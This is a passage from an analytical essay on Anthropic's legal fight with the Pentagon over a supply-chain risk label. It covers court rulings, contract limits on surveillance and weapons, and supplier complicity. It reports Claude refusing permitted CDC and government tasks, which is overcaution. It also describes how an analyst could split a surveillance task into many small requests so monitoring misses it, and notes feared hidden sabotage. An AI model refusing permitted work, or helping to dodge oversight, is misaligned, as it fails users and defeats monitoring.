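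### The rulings in California and Washington

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and struck down most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the designation or chance to answer it beforehand.

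Lin's other main ground was the procurement law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at an open refusal to change a contract. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before installing it. The government did not rebut this evidence but argued that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

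The ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits or keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in the case about the other procurement law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, and to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation. The majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract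 term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Judge Henderson dissented.

Lin had discussed similar incidents and gave them little weight. In one, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation but did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. These incidents are weak evidence of future sabotage, but better evidence that a model trained to refuse some requests might refuse one at a bad moment. The majority took that risk seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" (quoted by Reuters in the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting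 of Anthropic*, 2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The government had also appealed Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

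### The arguments for Anthropic and for the Pentagon

Anthropic can argue that a supplier may refuse to take part in uses it foresees and thinks wrong or unsafe. A law that permits the government to do something does not oblige any company to help. Anthropic also knows Claude's weaknesses better than most customers do, because it trained and tested the model. Amodei said the company would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangered American soldiers and civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *US judge sides with Anthropic*. The two bans should also have had little effect on the Pentagon, which has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

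The Pentagon's first argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can tighten surveillance law, but the public has no vote on a company's usage policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Vague terms would make such a veto more dangerous, because an officer might have to stop and ask whether a task counted as mass surveillance. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. The Pentagon also can't easily change suppliers during a war if it has built Claude into its planning.

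The two positions are closer than the public statements suggest. Thayer accepts that Anthropic could have refused to sell at all, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether a company may sell to the military on conditions. The Pentagon had worked under these two conditions for about two years and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance in that time, so it evidently found them tolerable. But it was using the technology more widely, and a customer may reasonably want different terms before it depends on a product.

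That is a good reason to change suppliers, but not to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded in court that no statute authorised the order barring that business. Subcontractors are a harder problem, because a defence contractor could still build Claude into a weapons system after the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this worry, and that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover it.

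### A request to summarise location data

Suppose the Pentagon lawfully buys a file of phone locations from a data broker. An analyst on a classified network asks Claude which phones came near a naval base more than three times in a month, and where their owners seem to sleep. If the law permits this analysis, "all lawful uses" would allow it, but it is less clear whether Anthropic's ban would prohibit it. Claude would produce the same list whether the analyst was looking for a foreign spy or for the organisers of a protest at the gates.

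The word "mass" is also hard to apply. Claude may have searched the movements of 2 million people to produce a list of 40 phones, and the list alone would hardly look like mass surveillance. The analyst could also split the work into 10,000 requests, each covering 200 phones, so that no single request looked alarming. A workable clause would have to count everyone whose data the customer searched over some period, not just the people in the results. It would also have to cover later uses, since another office might use the summary for something else a year later.

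In practice the Pentagon would decide what the task was for. The analyst knows why she asked, and government lawyers can interpret the contract. Anthropic can't see her prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software gives them, and the software can't block a request. Claude might refuse if its training had made it cautious about location data, but it would have only the analyst's stated reason for wanting the list.

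Anthropic would probably learn of a breach from a whistleblower, a partner company or a journalist. Microsoft was in a better position when it investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud, because it could at least examine its own business records for signs of what the customer was doing.

Anthropic can't see these tasks, which weakens its restriction but also weakens the Pentagon's complaint about a veto, because a supplier can't interrupt a task it doesn't know about. An operation might still stop if Claude refused a request or an officer obeyed the contract too cautiously. The Pentagon can test models for unwanted refusals, and clearer contract wording would help the officer.

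### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

Google's April 2026 agreement mentions limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons but still permits every lawful use, since that wording probably does not bind the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms prohibited similar uses outright. The Pentagon would therefore need an exception from Anthropic for those uses, but probably not from Google.

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had allegedly agreed to was "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he had just lost the customer to a rival. If the layer can block requests, it could stop a forbidden task on a classified network without anyone outside seeing the task, which Anthropic's contract terms could not do. But it could also block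 a request that an officer urgently needs, which was the Pentagon's worry about Claude.

xAI had less to give up. Among the commercial terms that Davidson and colleagues compared, only Anthropic's and OpenAI's had a category on surveillance and law enforcement, as with weapons, though Google's did include a clause about tracking people without consent. "All lawful uses" was therefore a bigger change for OpenAI than for xAI.

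### Complicity when the supplier cannot see the use

A restriction can reduce a supplier's complicity even if the supplier never sees whether the customer obeys it, because it can still make misuse less likely. Pentagon lawyers read contracts, a partner company may fear losing its licence if it breaks one, and an employee who notices a forbidden project has a specific breach to report. If the clause lowers the chance of a forbidden use from, say, 30 per cent to 10, it cuts the expected harm by two-thirds, and the supplier is less complicit on theories that base complicity on causal contribution. If the customer ignores the clause, the supplier contributes as much as it would have without one.

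The clause also shows that the supplier does not share the customer's purpose, which makes the supplier less blameworthy under Lepora and Goodin's account. Google's softer wording shows this almost as well but gives the customer less reason to change its behaviour. A supplier could therefore use such wording to distance itself from a harm without making the harm less likely.

Anthropic chose to sell Claude on the classified network, so it can't fully excuse misuse there by saying it didn't know, even though it didn't make the network secret. It could ask for the Pentagon's inspector general, or an auditor with the right clearance, to review the risk scores that Claude Gov already records and a sample of prompts, and to tell Anthropic only whether the military had broken the terms. That would make the restriction more credible without letting the company interrupt an operation. If the Pentagon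 refused any such check and a credible report of a breach then appeared, Anthropic would find it hard to justify continuing to supply Claude.

The two bans also do not reduce Anthropic's responsibility for the work it accepted. If Claude helps to identify a target, an officer approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a school, the military has not broken the ban on autonomous warfare. Anthropic would have to justify its part in that strike by the benefits of the work and the care it took to make Claude reliable.
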